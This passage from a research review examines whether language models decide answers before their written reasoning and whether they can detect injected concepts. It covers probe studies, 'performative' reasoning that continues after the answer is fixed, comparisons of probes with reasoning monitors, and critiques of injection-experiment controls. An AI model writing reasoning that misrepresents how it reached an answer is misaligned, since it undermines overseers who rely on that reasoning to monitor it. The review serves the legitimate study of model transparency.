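| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did best on the two tasks where reasoning hardly improved accuracy, as we would expect if the models already had their answers. Because the models sampled their text and no probe can predict later random draws, an AUC near 1 also means that the same question almost always gets the same answer. On those two tasks, the answer was nearly fixed before the reasoning began, but only as long as the model wrote its own reasoning. The edited reasoning changed more than half of the anachronism answers in every model.

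The logical deduction results are a reason to be cautious about the removal test. Removing the reasoning seldom changed the answer, yet the probe was weakest on this task. A model may be able to work out such an answer when it has to write it, so answering correctly without reasoning does not show that the answer was present beforehand.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of four-option questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science problems. Their probe combined activations from all the tokens so far. On MMLU-Redux, it predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over the whole reasoning, and was already accurate at the start. In 215 of 522 runs, its confidence stayed at 90% or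 more from start to finish. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower, rose gradually and averaged 68%.

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with a monitor, a second language model that identified which answer the reasoning so far pointed to. On MMLU-Redux, the probe identified the answer far earlier than the monitor did. The researchers call the reasoning in between performative, because the model keeps writing as though it were undecided. In smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the answer was harder to read early. The probe's average accuracy was 73% in the model with 32 billion parameters and 55% in the one with 1.5 billion, where it began near chance. This fits the idea that large models simply recall the answers to easy questions.

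By July 2026, *Committed Before Reasoning* treated it as established that activations encode answers before the reasoning. That is a fair reading of these results if "encode" means only that a probe can predict the answer. Calling the signal a decision requires ruling out other things that would predict the answer equally well.

### Reading the next word instead of the answer

A probe placed within the reasoning may be reading the candidate that the model is about to name. To measure how much this contributes, Han and colleagues trained two probes of the same type at the same token, one to predict the candidate that the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer. They chose tokens just before the model named a wrong candidate, so the two targets always differed.

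They define the emission gap as

gap = [Acc(next) − null(next)] − [Acc(final) − null(final)]

where Acc is a probe's accuracy and null is the accuracy of guessing. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. A guess at the next mention is right 1/(K − 1) of the time, because the next mention is never the correct answer. A large positive gap means that the activations reveal the coming word much better than the coming answer.

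The main test used synthetic puzzles in which every candidate appears once, in the same role, so the wording does not reveal the answer. Han and colleagues analysed correct runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one.

| Model | Next mention (guessing) | Final answer (guessing) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) | .696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) | .575 |

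The final answer became readable in Qwen3.5-4B only as the model was about to write it. Probe accuracy was .182 sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, .393 four tokens before, and .857 one token before, then fell to .389 two tokens after. An investigator with only a final-answer probe could easily have mistaken that peak for the moment of decision.

The probe might have been insensitive to final answers, so Han and colleagues added an answer signal to the activations at known strengths. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was .317 at a tenth of full strength and .249 at a thirtieth, still above the .221 with no added signal. Any natural signal of the same form must therefore have been very weak, although the model could hold the answer in some other form.

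A probe that finds the answer early may only be detecting words the model is about to write. This is a bigger problem for probes placed within the reasoning than for those placed before it. Cox and colleagues probe at a colon in the prompt, where the next word begins an explanation rather than the answer. Their probe could still be detecting an upcoming opening sentence that reveals the answer. Cox and colleagues themselves suggest that it may detect general concepts such as "implausible", from which an observer can infer the answer, rather than a representation of "my answer".

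### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also report a result that goes the other way. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. Their probe, like Boppana and colleagues', combined activations from all the tokens so far. They fixed the analysis rules before generating the data. The test covered 467 questions that the probes had not been trained on, and used every reasoning token that was followed within 64 tokens by a mention of an option other than the model's final answer.

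Both targets could be decoded, but the final answer was much easier to decode. At layer 22, the final-answer probe beat always guessing the most common letter by .628, and the next-mention probe beat it by .230. This gap of .398 was almost the same at layer 31. The comparison somewhat favours the final answer, which stays constant throughout a run while the next mention keeps changing. But the final-answer probe still did better when Han and colleagues divided each improvement by the largest improvement possible.

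Further checks make it hard to attribute this signal to recent or imminent text. The final-answer probe still beat the baseline by .402 at tokens before the reasoning had referred to any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. A probe that had merely picked up the correct answer from the question would have given the correct answer more often. Some of the wrong options may have been tempting enough for an outsider to predict, and the 80% includes tokens written after the model had mentioned its answer. Even so, this result is better evidence that a probe can read a model's own upcoming answer than high accuracy on questions the model gets right.

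The reason the order reversed is unknown. The two experiments differed in model, task, type of probe, choice of tokens and reasoning mode. The model cannot fully explain the reversal, because Qwen3.5-4B also favoured the final answer in an exploratory test on MMLU. Han and colleagues tried to separate the factors by running the newer method on the synthetic puzzles, but the next-mention probes failed to train on them.

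The type of probe matters. In Boppana and colleagues' data, a linear probe that read one token at a time averaged only 32% accuracy, where guessing gives about 28%. Han and colleagues' small probe at the end of MMLU prompts did similarly, scoring 26.6% against a chance level of 25.0%. So a failed single-token probe is poor evidence that the answer is absent.

A more powerful probe may instead compute part of the answer itself. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it scored near chance on new questions. But random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so that probe would have failed whether or not the original probe was computing part of the answer.

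### Using a text-only reader as the baseline

Unless an experimenter intervenes, anyone with a copy of the model could compute its activations from the text. A probe therefore never finds information that the text lacks, but the model's processing may have made that information much easier to extract. To test whether it did, the investigator uses the same examples to train a text-only reader, a predictor that sees the text but not the activations. Like the probe, it predicts the answer the model will give, not the correct answer. If the probe is more accurate, the difference is the part of its success that this reader's performance doesn't account for.

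Boppana and colleagues' monitor is a weak baseline for judging what the probe detected. It was told "Do not solve the question yourself" and had to answer "N/A" unless the reasoning clearly favoured an option. Those rules suit a study of when the reasoning reveals the answer. But on an easy recall question, another capable model could usually predict DeepSeek-R1's answer just by answering the question. The probe's lead over the monitor therefore does not show that it detected anything that could not be predicted from the question alone.

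Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues report a text-only baseline for their probes. Such a baseline would be especially useful for BFCL. Its requests that suit an available tool come from a different part of the benchmark than those that suit none, so a probe might partly be detecting which part a request came from.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) included such a baseline. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. The text-only reader was a simple classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. Mendi and Bent compared the model in its reasoning mode with a version they had fine-tuned to give its decision immediately.

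| Version of the model | Moment | Probe AUC | Text-only AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | Before reasoning | .664 | .631 |
| Reasons first | After reasoning | .976 | – |
| Fine-tuned to decide at once | Before the decision | .997 | .621 |

Whether a probe can read the decision from the prompt depends on how the model was trained and run. For the version that reasons first, the probe did only slightly better than the word counts, and it stayed at about that level for at least three quarters of the reasoning. This is a counterexample to the idea that models generally decide before they reason.

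The two high scores are harder to interpret. The fine-tuned version writes its decision at the next token, so a probe could read the decision just because the model is about to write it. The score of .976 comes from the end of the reasoning, when the text may already state the decision. The baseline covers only the prompt, so it doesn't account for this.

Each conversation had one of five kinds of gap that the model could fill, such as a factual error or an undefined term. A second probe suggests that the early activations contain information about the kind of gap. Before the reasoning, the probe identified it with 51% accuracy, compared with about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 34%. The model seems to represent the kind of gap before it determines its response.

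Mendi and Bent also show how easily a dataset can make a decision appear to come early. Many of the conversations that called for silence came from a different source than those that called for speaking, so a probe could succeed by recognising the source. When they compared only conversations of the same kind, the early score was low. That low score also depended on using three-line extracts. With complete conversations, the probe modestly beat the text baseline before the reasoning.

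Other probes have clearly beaten a word-count baseline. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) asked language models to draw on a grid and predicted the drawings from activations recorded before the models began. In all eight models, the probes explained more of the variation than the baseline did, by an average of 16 percentage points. An earlier version of the experiment tried to predict one particular drawing for each prompt. That left little room for improvement, because the baseline already scored .625 and no probe could beat the average of a model's own repeated drawings, which scored .688.

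Word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore word order and most of a text's meaning. A result that beats them may still be less accurate than the predictions a language model could make from the same text.

### Predicting whether the model will be right

Some probes predict whether a model's answer will be correct, rather than what the answer will be. If a model could use such a signal, it could identify when its answer was likely to be wrong. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations from six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters at the end of each question, before the models began to answer. They trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on trivia and five other kinds of question.

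They compared the probe with the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that each model stated when asked, and with a text-only predictor. This predictor used a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question and, like the probe, was trained on trivia questions to predict which ones a given model would get right. The table gives the range of AUC across the six models.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Text-only predictor | Probe |
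|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | .50–.64 | .76–.85 | .73–.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | .50–.64 | .58–.72 | .68–.83 |
| Countries of cities | .50–.76 | .66–.71 | .73–.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | .50–.91 | .34–.53 | .78–.86 |
| Olympic medals | .50–.67 | .57–.64 | .59–.77 |
| Mathematical word problems | .50–.60 | .56–.60 | .50–.60 |

The probe beat stated confidence in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question type. Two of the three exceptions involved Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence scored .91 against the probe's .84 on arithmetic, and .60 against .50 on mathematical word problems. On the word problems, no method did much better than chance for any model.

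On trivia, the text-only predictor beat the probe for five of the six models, but the probe usually did better on new kinds of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's competence that the wording of the question does not. The probe's success on new topics supports this, but the signal may partly reflect how famous the subject is. Among the people whose birth years one model got right, the highest-scoring included Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and an outsider could guess that a model would know theirs.

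*Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes a better control, which is to train the probe on a different model's activations for the same question. Those activations also reflect public features such as fame and subject, but not whether the first model recalled the fact. Only the advantage of a probe trained on the first model's own activations would count as private knowledge.

Probes that read the start of an answer need further controls. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. An earlier version described its probe as "strictly pre-answer" because it read only the text before the final-answer line. In one set of logic questions, 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion before that line. This output leakage means the probe could have been checking an answer already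 stated in the text instead of predicting one.

Kirin then restricted the probe to the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe's AUC was .758, against .515 for the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. Much of the probe's performance could come from recognising hard questions. On a second set of questions, those word probabilities combined with simple facts about each question did about as well as the probe.

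To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But two answers to the same question start from the same internal state, so their activations can differ only because the model sampled different words. The text therefore also contained whatever information distinguished the answers, and a fine-tuned language model given the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe.

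### Whether the model uses the signal or can report it

A probe may read a signal that has no influence on the model, and the model may be unable to report even a signal that does influence it. Tests by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues provide some evidence of influence. Some models occasionally answered "I don't know" despite instructions to give an answer, and the probe scored those questions lower than questions the models attempted and got wrong. The signal the probe reads might lead a model to abstain, but the question's obscurity could also cause both the low score and the abstention.

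Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation less than half as often per step in runs where the probe was confident throughout. They also checked whether these remarks came before or after shifts in the probe's reading. The order varied with the model, the questions and the size of the time window, so the order does not show whether the internal change leads to the remark or the reverse.

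Pushing the activations along the probe's direction tests influence more directly, and it changed some answers in experiments by both Esakkiraja et al. and Cox et al. Kirin, however, could not use the correctness signal to improve the model's answers, and states that nothing in the work shows that the model accesses that signal.

The comparison between the probe and stated confidence is uneven, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples while the models had no training in stating their confidence for this test. The gap between them therefore does not establish that models cannot report the signal. Several of the models' scores were almost exactly .50, which is what a model would get by giving the same number every time. Such a model might have access to the signal and still report it badly.

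*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) makes the comparison fairer by fine-tuning the models themselves, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the right answers. When the models saw only the questions, there was again little sign that either had special knowledge of itself.

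Qwen's better predictions count against privileged access, which requires a model to know more about itself than an outsider does. They do not rule out introspective access, because Llama may have used its own internal state and still predicted less well than Qwen. None of the four main probing studies tests for introspective access either, since none involved asking a model whether it had already decided.

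## What it shows when a model reports an injected concept at once

In the injection experiment, Lindsey asked a model about its own state and knew what that state was. Lindsey first told the model that half the trials would include an injection. After a preset reply of "Ok.", Lindsey asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began at the line break before that question and continued to the end of the answer.

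The concepts came from 50 randomly chosen words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes". Lindsey tried four injection strengths at layers spread through the network, with 50 trials for each combination. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials, when the injection had a strength of 2 and was made about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

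These samples are small, but the difference between injected and uninjected trials is much too large to be chance. Ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true success rate from 11% to 33%, and picking the best combination afterwards biases the observed rate slightly upward. No false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%.

Lindsey infers from the early "yes" that the detection happens internally, as in argument A. The timing counts against only one other explanation, that the model read a concept word it had already written. The injection may also push every answer towards "yes", or favour whichever answer lets the model mention the concept. An early "yes" doesn't count against these explanations, because the injection is still acting on the model while it answers and would affect even the first word.

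### Reading a word it has written

Models do sometimes notice an injection from its effect on their own text. In one trial, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model first denied detecting anything and started to describe its mental state as typical. It then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, continued "wait, that's odd", and only after that said it had detected something.

Lindsey instructed the judging model, Claude Sonnet 4, not to count an answer as a success if it affirmed a detection only after writing the injected word or a close relative of it. The successes therefore all affirm the detection first, and they would do so even if the model wrote the word first in half of its correct reports. Finding out which usually comes first requires counting the rejected answers too.

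The scoring rule undermines any claim about whether the model usually reports a detection before or after it names the injected word. But the rule cannot explain why the model reports a detection before the word in 20% of answers with an injection, yet never reports one in answers without an injection.

The rule is also loose enough to accept a detection that comes "along with" the word. The judge's examples of acceptable answers include "I find myself being drawn to the idea of", followed by the word. A model with an impulse to say the word could write that sentence without having detected anything first, as in Lindsey's example of a model made to say "love". So the 20% may include answers that are not early detections.

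Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether an odd word is enough to prompt a "yes". They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In one version, they replaced the preset "Ok." with a concept word such as "Bread.", so that the model appeared to have blurted it out. Without an injection, neither model then claimed to detect one, although in Lindsey's experiments Claude models usually disowned a random word the experimenter had inserted in their reply. With an injection, the planted word raised the detection rate by at most 11 percentage points in Qwen and 8 in Llama.

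A visible concept word therefore seems to add little. However, the planted word came before the question, while "amphitheaters" interrupted the answer. Other words in an answer might also hint at the concept, and a reader who sees only the text could check for that. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports that only one earlier study gave the visible output to an independent observer, and that study was about sampling temperature, not injection. Scoring only the first token, as Zou and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

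### A push towards "yes"

To test whether injection biases the model toward answering yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as "Are you a human?" and "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often than it did without injection.

In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Victor Godet argues that counting answers can miss the bias towards "yes". On his account, injection confuses the model, which pulls the log-odds of "yes" against "no" towards zero. Every confident "no" moves towards "yes", but only the less confident ones move far enough to become "yes". The table shows the effect of an injection that adds 5 to the log-odds for two questions, using invented starting values.

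| Question | Log-odds before | "Yes" before | Log-odds after | "Yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −5 | 0.7% | 0 | 50% |
| Do you believe that 1+1=3? | −12 | 0.0006% | −7 | 0.09% |

The injection moves both questions equally, but someone counting answers would conclude that it affected only the question about injected thoughts.

Godet asked Mistral 22B, a fairly small open model, whether it detected an injected thought and whether 1+1=3, while injecting a pattern for text in capital letters. The log-odds of a "yes" rose in much the same way for both questions across layers and strengths. At an intermediate strength, the model said yes to the injected thought and no to 1+1=3, so anyone counting only its answers would have concluded that it detected the injection. Godet adds that the experiment has no bearing on larger models. A reader who repeated it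 on Gemma 2 models found that the results for the two questions differed clearly for some concepts and hardly at all for others.

One of Lindsey's results may show the same bias. When the prompt did not mention injection and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers given under injection suggested any awareness of the concept. The model was not confident enough in answering "no" to this question to mask a bias toward "yes", so confusion could explain the rise, but so could a vague sense that something was wrong.

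Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that resemble the original more closely. They kept the story about a researcher who injects thoughts, but asked whether another model had received one, whether the researcher had given the model the feeling of having hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen reported injections in the other model as often as in itself, so its detection rate at those layers may reflect only a bias that the prompt creates. Even at one of the better layers, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials and answered yes to the cow question in 16%.

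At those better layers, however, the model answered "yes" more often to the question about its own injection than to any control question. Some detection therefore remains after comparison with the controls, though the raw rates overstate how much.

Lederman and Mahowald also converted the states of the middle layers into odds of "yes" against "no". When a model denied a real injection, those odds were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On simple questions whose answer was obviously "no", injection lowered the odds. Godet's account predicts a rise in both cases, so this is strong evidence that confusion alone does not explain the results in these larger models.

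*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests a simpler version of the objection, in which some concepts happen to point in a direction that promotes "yes". If that were the whole explanation, a pattern and its exact opposite could not both trigger detection. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. In 23% of pairs, the model reported a detection both times.

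This rules out a single "yes" direction as the full explanation, but injection in any direction could still confuse the model. The paper's account of the mechanism partly resembles Godet's. Injection works largely by suppressing components that promote a default "no". When the researchers restored those components to their uninjected values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while removing components that promote "yes" made little difference. To tell detection from confusion, we need to know whether injection also makes the model less inclined to answer "no" to unrelated questions.

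Asking where the injection occurred avoids the problem of a push towards "yes", since that push does not favour one position over another. Godet later tried this on small models without expecting it to work. It worked, and Godet wrote that the result "has updated me quite a bit".

### A correlation of 0.999

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) examined the same bias in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested injection at eight layers and five strengths, and measured how far each of the 40 settings moved the log-odds of "yes", both for a question about an injected thought and for control questions whose answer was obviously "no". The two shifts correlated at 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.006, with a margin of 0.033. They conclude that in small models injection makes "yes" more likely whatever the question.

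The shifts on the two questions were equal in size, which supports that conclusion. The correlation alone would not, because it would be perfect even if every injection shifted the log-odds of "yes" twice as far on the detection question as on the control. Equal shifts also suggest a constant push towards "yes", rather than Godet's pull towards even odds, unless both questions started from about the same log-odds.

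The paper's appendix contradicts this reading. It gives the same correlation and the same −0.006 ± 0.033 for a different set of 12 settings, with strengths up to 250. There, −0.006 is the average log-odds on the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", not a difference between two shifts. The appendix concludes that the model's "yes" reflects sensitivity to the injection rather than a general bias.

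That conclusion does not follow. With log-odds near zero, the injected model would on average be undecided about whether 1+1=3, as Godet's account predicts. A correlation of 0.999 would also mean that the log-odds for the detection question rose and fell with those for the control. Two different measurements are very unlikely to give identical figures, so at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong. The main text's conclusion follows from the figures it reports, but someone should check them against the data before relying on them.

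This model may have access to the injection even if the yes-or-no question is useless for it. When Hahami and colleagues asked which of five sentences contained the injection, Llama-3.1-8B was right about 88% of the time at the best layer and strength, compared with 20% for guessing. Its performance depended heavily on those settings. With ten sentences, it averaged only 16.8% across all settings, compared with 10% for guessing.

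### A way to mention the concept

Injection makes a model more likely to talk about the concept, and saying that it detects an injection gives it an obvious opening to do so. Lindsey therefore added a line to the prompt inviting the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. With so few trials, Lindsey could have missed a change in the true rate of around 15 percentage points in either direction.

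*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a more decisive test. The prompt offered a reward for detecting an injection but threatened a penalty for mentioning any concept, so answering "yes" no longer gave the model an opening to name one. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives. A tendency to mention the concept is therefore unlikely to explain most of the detections in these models.

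### Removing the injection before the question

In Lindsey's design, the injection continues while the model answers, so it acts directly on the computation that produces the "yes". To see whether this matters, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the user's message. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed. They found no significant difference at four layers, and continuous injection had only a small advantage at most of the others. Detection in Qwen therefore does not require the injection to continue during the answer, although in both versions the injection was running while the model processed the question.

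*Latent Introspection*, by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, removes the injection even earlier and controls for output leakage most cleanly. The researchers wrote both the user's first message and the model's reply in advance. They injected one of nine concepts while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed that text, so the injection changed the key-value cache but none of the words. They then removed the injection, added the question and the opening words "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

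With no background document, injection barely changed the answer. The researchers then expanded the first message with a document explaining how a transformer can draw on its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The text was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come through the cache. In this experiment, premise 2 of argument A, that the text contains no evidence of the state, is true by design.

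The design does not rule out a general push towards "yes", so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked control questions. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on those with obvious answers, but a general push could have an effect that small if the starting probability was very low. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds, and the same shift would raise a 0.001% probability of "yes" to only 0.08%.

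Four questions on which the model was less certain, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are more informative. Injection raised the probability of a wrong "yes" to these by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions the answers to them shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. This would be expected if injection mainly disturbed uncertain answers. All four questions are also among Lindsey's 20 controls, where Opus 4.1 showed no increase. But Opus may be more certain of the answers, in which case these questions would be no better at exposing a bias than the obvious ones.

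Replacing the concept with random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the answers. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that disturbances of the same size can do different amounts of damage, so random noise may disrupt the model's processing less than a concept does. Lindsey likewise found that random patterns had to be much stronger than concepts before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

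*Latent Introspection* also reports that when the document was a poetic text about attention, the model said "yes" 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one. A constant push towards "yes" would have raised that rate, as would a pull towards even odds. The injection's effect depends on the question and its context, so no single bias explains all the results.

The explanatory document can also bias a model toward answering "yes". In Llama-3.3-70B, it raised the false positive rate to 97% and lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These figures imply that the model answered "yes" on about 73% of injected trials, so an experimenter who tested only those trials might have thought it was a good detector. The false positive rate has to be measured again for every model and every prompt.

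### What the "yes" is about

An immediate "yes" that depends on the injection, with no clue in the text, shows that something inside the model influenced the answer. A merely confused model would also fit this description, because its confusion is internal and affects the first word. But in at least some models, confusion does not adequately explain the results of the stricter control questions and the tests that ask for a position. Together with the cache experiment, these results are good evidence of introspective access to the fact that something unusual has happened.

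It is less clear whether the model represents that fact as being about its own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that in an experiment with only injected and normal trials, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

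*Latent Introspection* contains a similar result. In some trials, the model was falsely told that the researcher had retrained its weights to favour a concept, and was asked whether it detected this. With the explanatory document, accuracy was 84% under this false description and 70% under the true one. The model was responding to the injection, but its "yes" did not show that it knew what kind of change had occurred.

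Two arguments support a richer interpretation. Zou and colleagues argue that their models process information about the internal state and regulate whether to express it before they answer, and they regard this as a functional form of metacognition. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an argument by Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett that detection is the best available test against one kind of shortcut, in which an intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the state that the report describes. A pattern for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection, so the model cannot answer "yes" just by putting the pattern into words.

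That makes the detection more impressive than the naming, but detection does not require self-monitoring in the strong sense. Singh and colleagues describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state exceeds a threshold. Its report would be immediate and accurate and depend on the state through an internal route. The program would therefore have introspective access as defined here, without representing the state as its own.

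## Why detecting an injection comes before naming it

A model can correctly report that someone has injected a concept but name the wrong one. Lindsey counted such answers as failures, so those results don't show how common they are. Lederman and Mahowald scored detection and identification separately for 821 concepts. They argue that Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it. They base this partly on timing, since the models claim a detection first, name wrong concepts soon afterwards, and name right ones last.

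### Wrong guesses

Both rates depended heavily on the layer where Lederman and Mahowald injected the concept. The table gives the range across layers and the two wrong names they highlight.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a detection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
| "Apple", as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| "Dog", as a share of wrong names | 6.0% | 5.0% |

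The rates exclude incoherent answers, which were common at high strengths and late layers. Neither model produced a false detection in runs without an injection, but there were only 30 such runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The actual false-positive rates could be as high as about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 3,542 were "apple". The rest also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If detection drew on the content of the injection, we would expect many of the wrong names to be close in meaning to the injected concepts.

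However, their scoring does not count near misses as wrong guesses. They told the language model that graded the answers to accept any related concept, such as "weather" for "lightning". But this cannot explain the whole result. Even with this lenient scoring, Qwen's rate of correct naming never exceeded 13.9%, while its detection rate at layer 30 was 53.9%, so at most about a quarter of its detections there came with a related name.

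It is unclear why the models guess "apple" so often. Without an injection, Qwen gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". Llama gives it 0.01% for "Name a word", yet "apple" is its most common wrong guess. The injection itself may play a part. Without an injection, Qwen answered no when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits. When Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts such as "editor" and "statement", it answered yes in 22.7% of trials.

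### Questions about hands and about another model

Some of the detections may be correct only by coincidence, since Qwen also falsely claimed to feel hands in 29% of trials when the injection was at layer 30 with a strength of 6. Lederman and Mahowald also asked about visual images, touch and seeing the researcher's face. At the same layers, Qwen made each of these false claims less often than it reported an injection.

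Lederman and Mahowald have become less confident about another control, in which Qwen judged whether a different model had received an injection. At early layers, Qwen answered yes much less often about the other model than about itself. In an earlier version of their paper, they took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state rather than inferring it.

But the two prompts also differed in length. The question about the other model came after a long transcript, while the question about Qwen itself was part of a short conversation. When Lederman and Mahowald rewrote the long prompt so that the transcript was about Qwen, Qwen's detection rate at early layers was also low. When they used a short prompt about another model, called "Chat", Qwen said yes far more often than it had with the long version, though often still less than it did about itself.

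This affects their timing results. They measured word positions at layers 20 to 35 because Qwen rarely reported injections in the other model there, but prompt length may explain this. The questions about hands and other impossible experiences are better evidence that Qwen detects injections at these layers, because those questions had the same short format as the original one.

### The order of the words

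Lederman and Mahowald recorded where Qwen's answers first named a concept. Wrong names, such as "apple", appeared about 12 words in on average. Correct names appeared after about 15 words when they injected the concept at layer 20, and after about 43 words when they injected it at layer 35. They also had a language model grade progressively longer openings of 2,915 coherent answers from one setting at layer 35. Many answers made the detection clear from the first token, while wrong names appeared later and correct names later still.

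The gap between the "yes" and the name is weak evidence about when the information became available, because a model that had both pieces of information from the start could write the same answer. In the prompt, the question of whether the model detects a thought comes before the question of what the thought is about, so a fluent answer will usually follow that order. For example, the name is the eleventh word in "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about apple".

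The timing gap between wrong and correct names is more informative. Correct names are rarer, but rarity alone would not make them appear later. Suppose that at every word a model has a 6% chance of naming "apple" and a 2% chance of naming the right concept, and stops at the first name. It will say "apple" three times as often, but either name will come after about 12 words on average. If correct names come later, either they must become more likely relative to wrong names as the answer goes on, or the answers that contain them must differ in some other way, such as being more hesitant.

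The averages also leave out answers that never name anything, so 43 words is not the time Qwen typically needs to find the right name. It may not be typical even of correct answers. If 65% of the correct names came at word 12 and the rest at word 100, the average would still be about 43. A better measure is the share of all injected runs that have named the right concept by each word. The grading of successive openings comes closer to this because it includes answers that have not yet named anything. Wrong names still come before correct ones in that grading.

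The delay has at least two possible explanations. The model may have access to the content of the injection but retrieve it slowly. Or the injection may keep making the concept's word more likely until it replaces the default guess, without the model ever recognising what was injected. Lederman and Mahowald prefer the second explanation. They suggest that Qwen guesses "apple" by default unless the injection is strong enough to change its answer.

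### Stopping the injection before the answer

If the injection supplies the name by influencing the answer as Qwen writes it, stopping the injection beforehand should make Qwen name the concept less often. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in the experiment that left Qwen's detection rate almost unchanged. For injections at layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the concept significantly less often when the injection stopped at the end of the prompt. Many of the names at those layers therefore depend on the injection continuing while Qwen writes its answer.

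At layers 20 to 40, however, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often the concept appeared. These include all four layers at which word positions were measured. The experiment therefore does not show that continued injection causes the delay of up to 43 words, although continued injection could affect when the name appears without affecting how often.

It would help to stop the injection before the answer begins and measure the word positions again. If correct names still came just as late, injection during the answer could not be the cause of the delay. Slow access would still not be the only explanation, because the keys and values stored while the model read the prompt could keep making the concept's word more likely.

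Lederman and Mahowald also argue that detection and identification use separate mechanisms, because some changes affect one more than the other. Planting the concept's word in the model's earlier reply raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. Naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and 9.3 in Llama.

A single weak signal could produce the same pattern. Answering yes or no takes at most one bit, while picking one of 821 equally likely concepts takes log₂(821), or about 9.7 bits. A weak signal might therefore be enough to detect the injection but not to name it, and anything that strengthened or weakened the signal would affect naming more than detection. To rule this out, researchers need to find a change that affects detection much more than naming.

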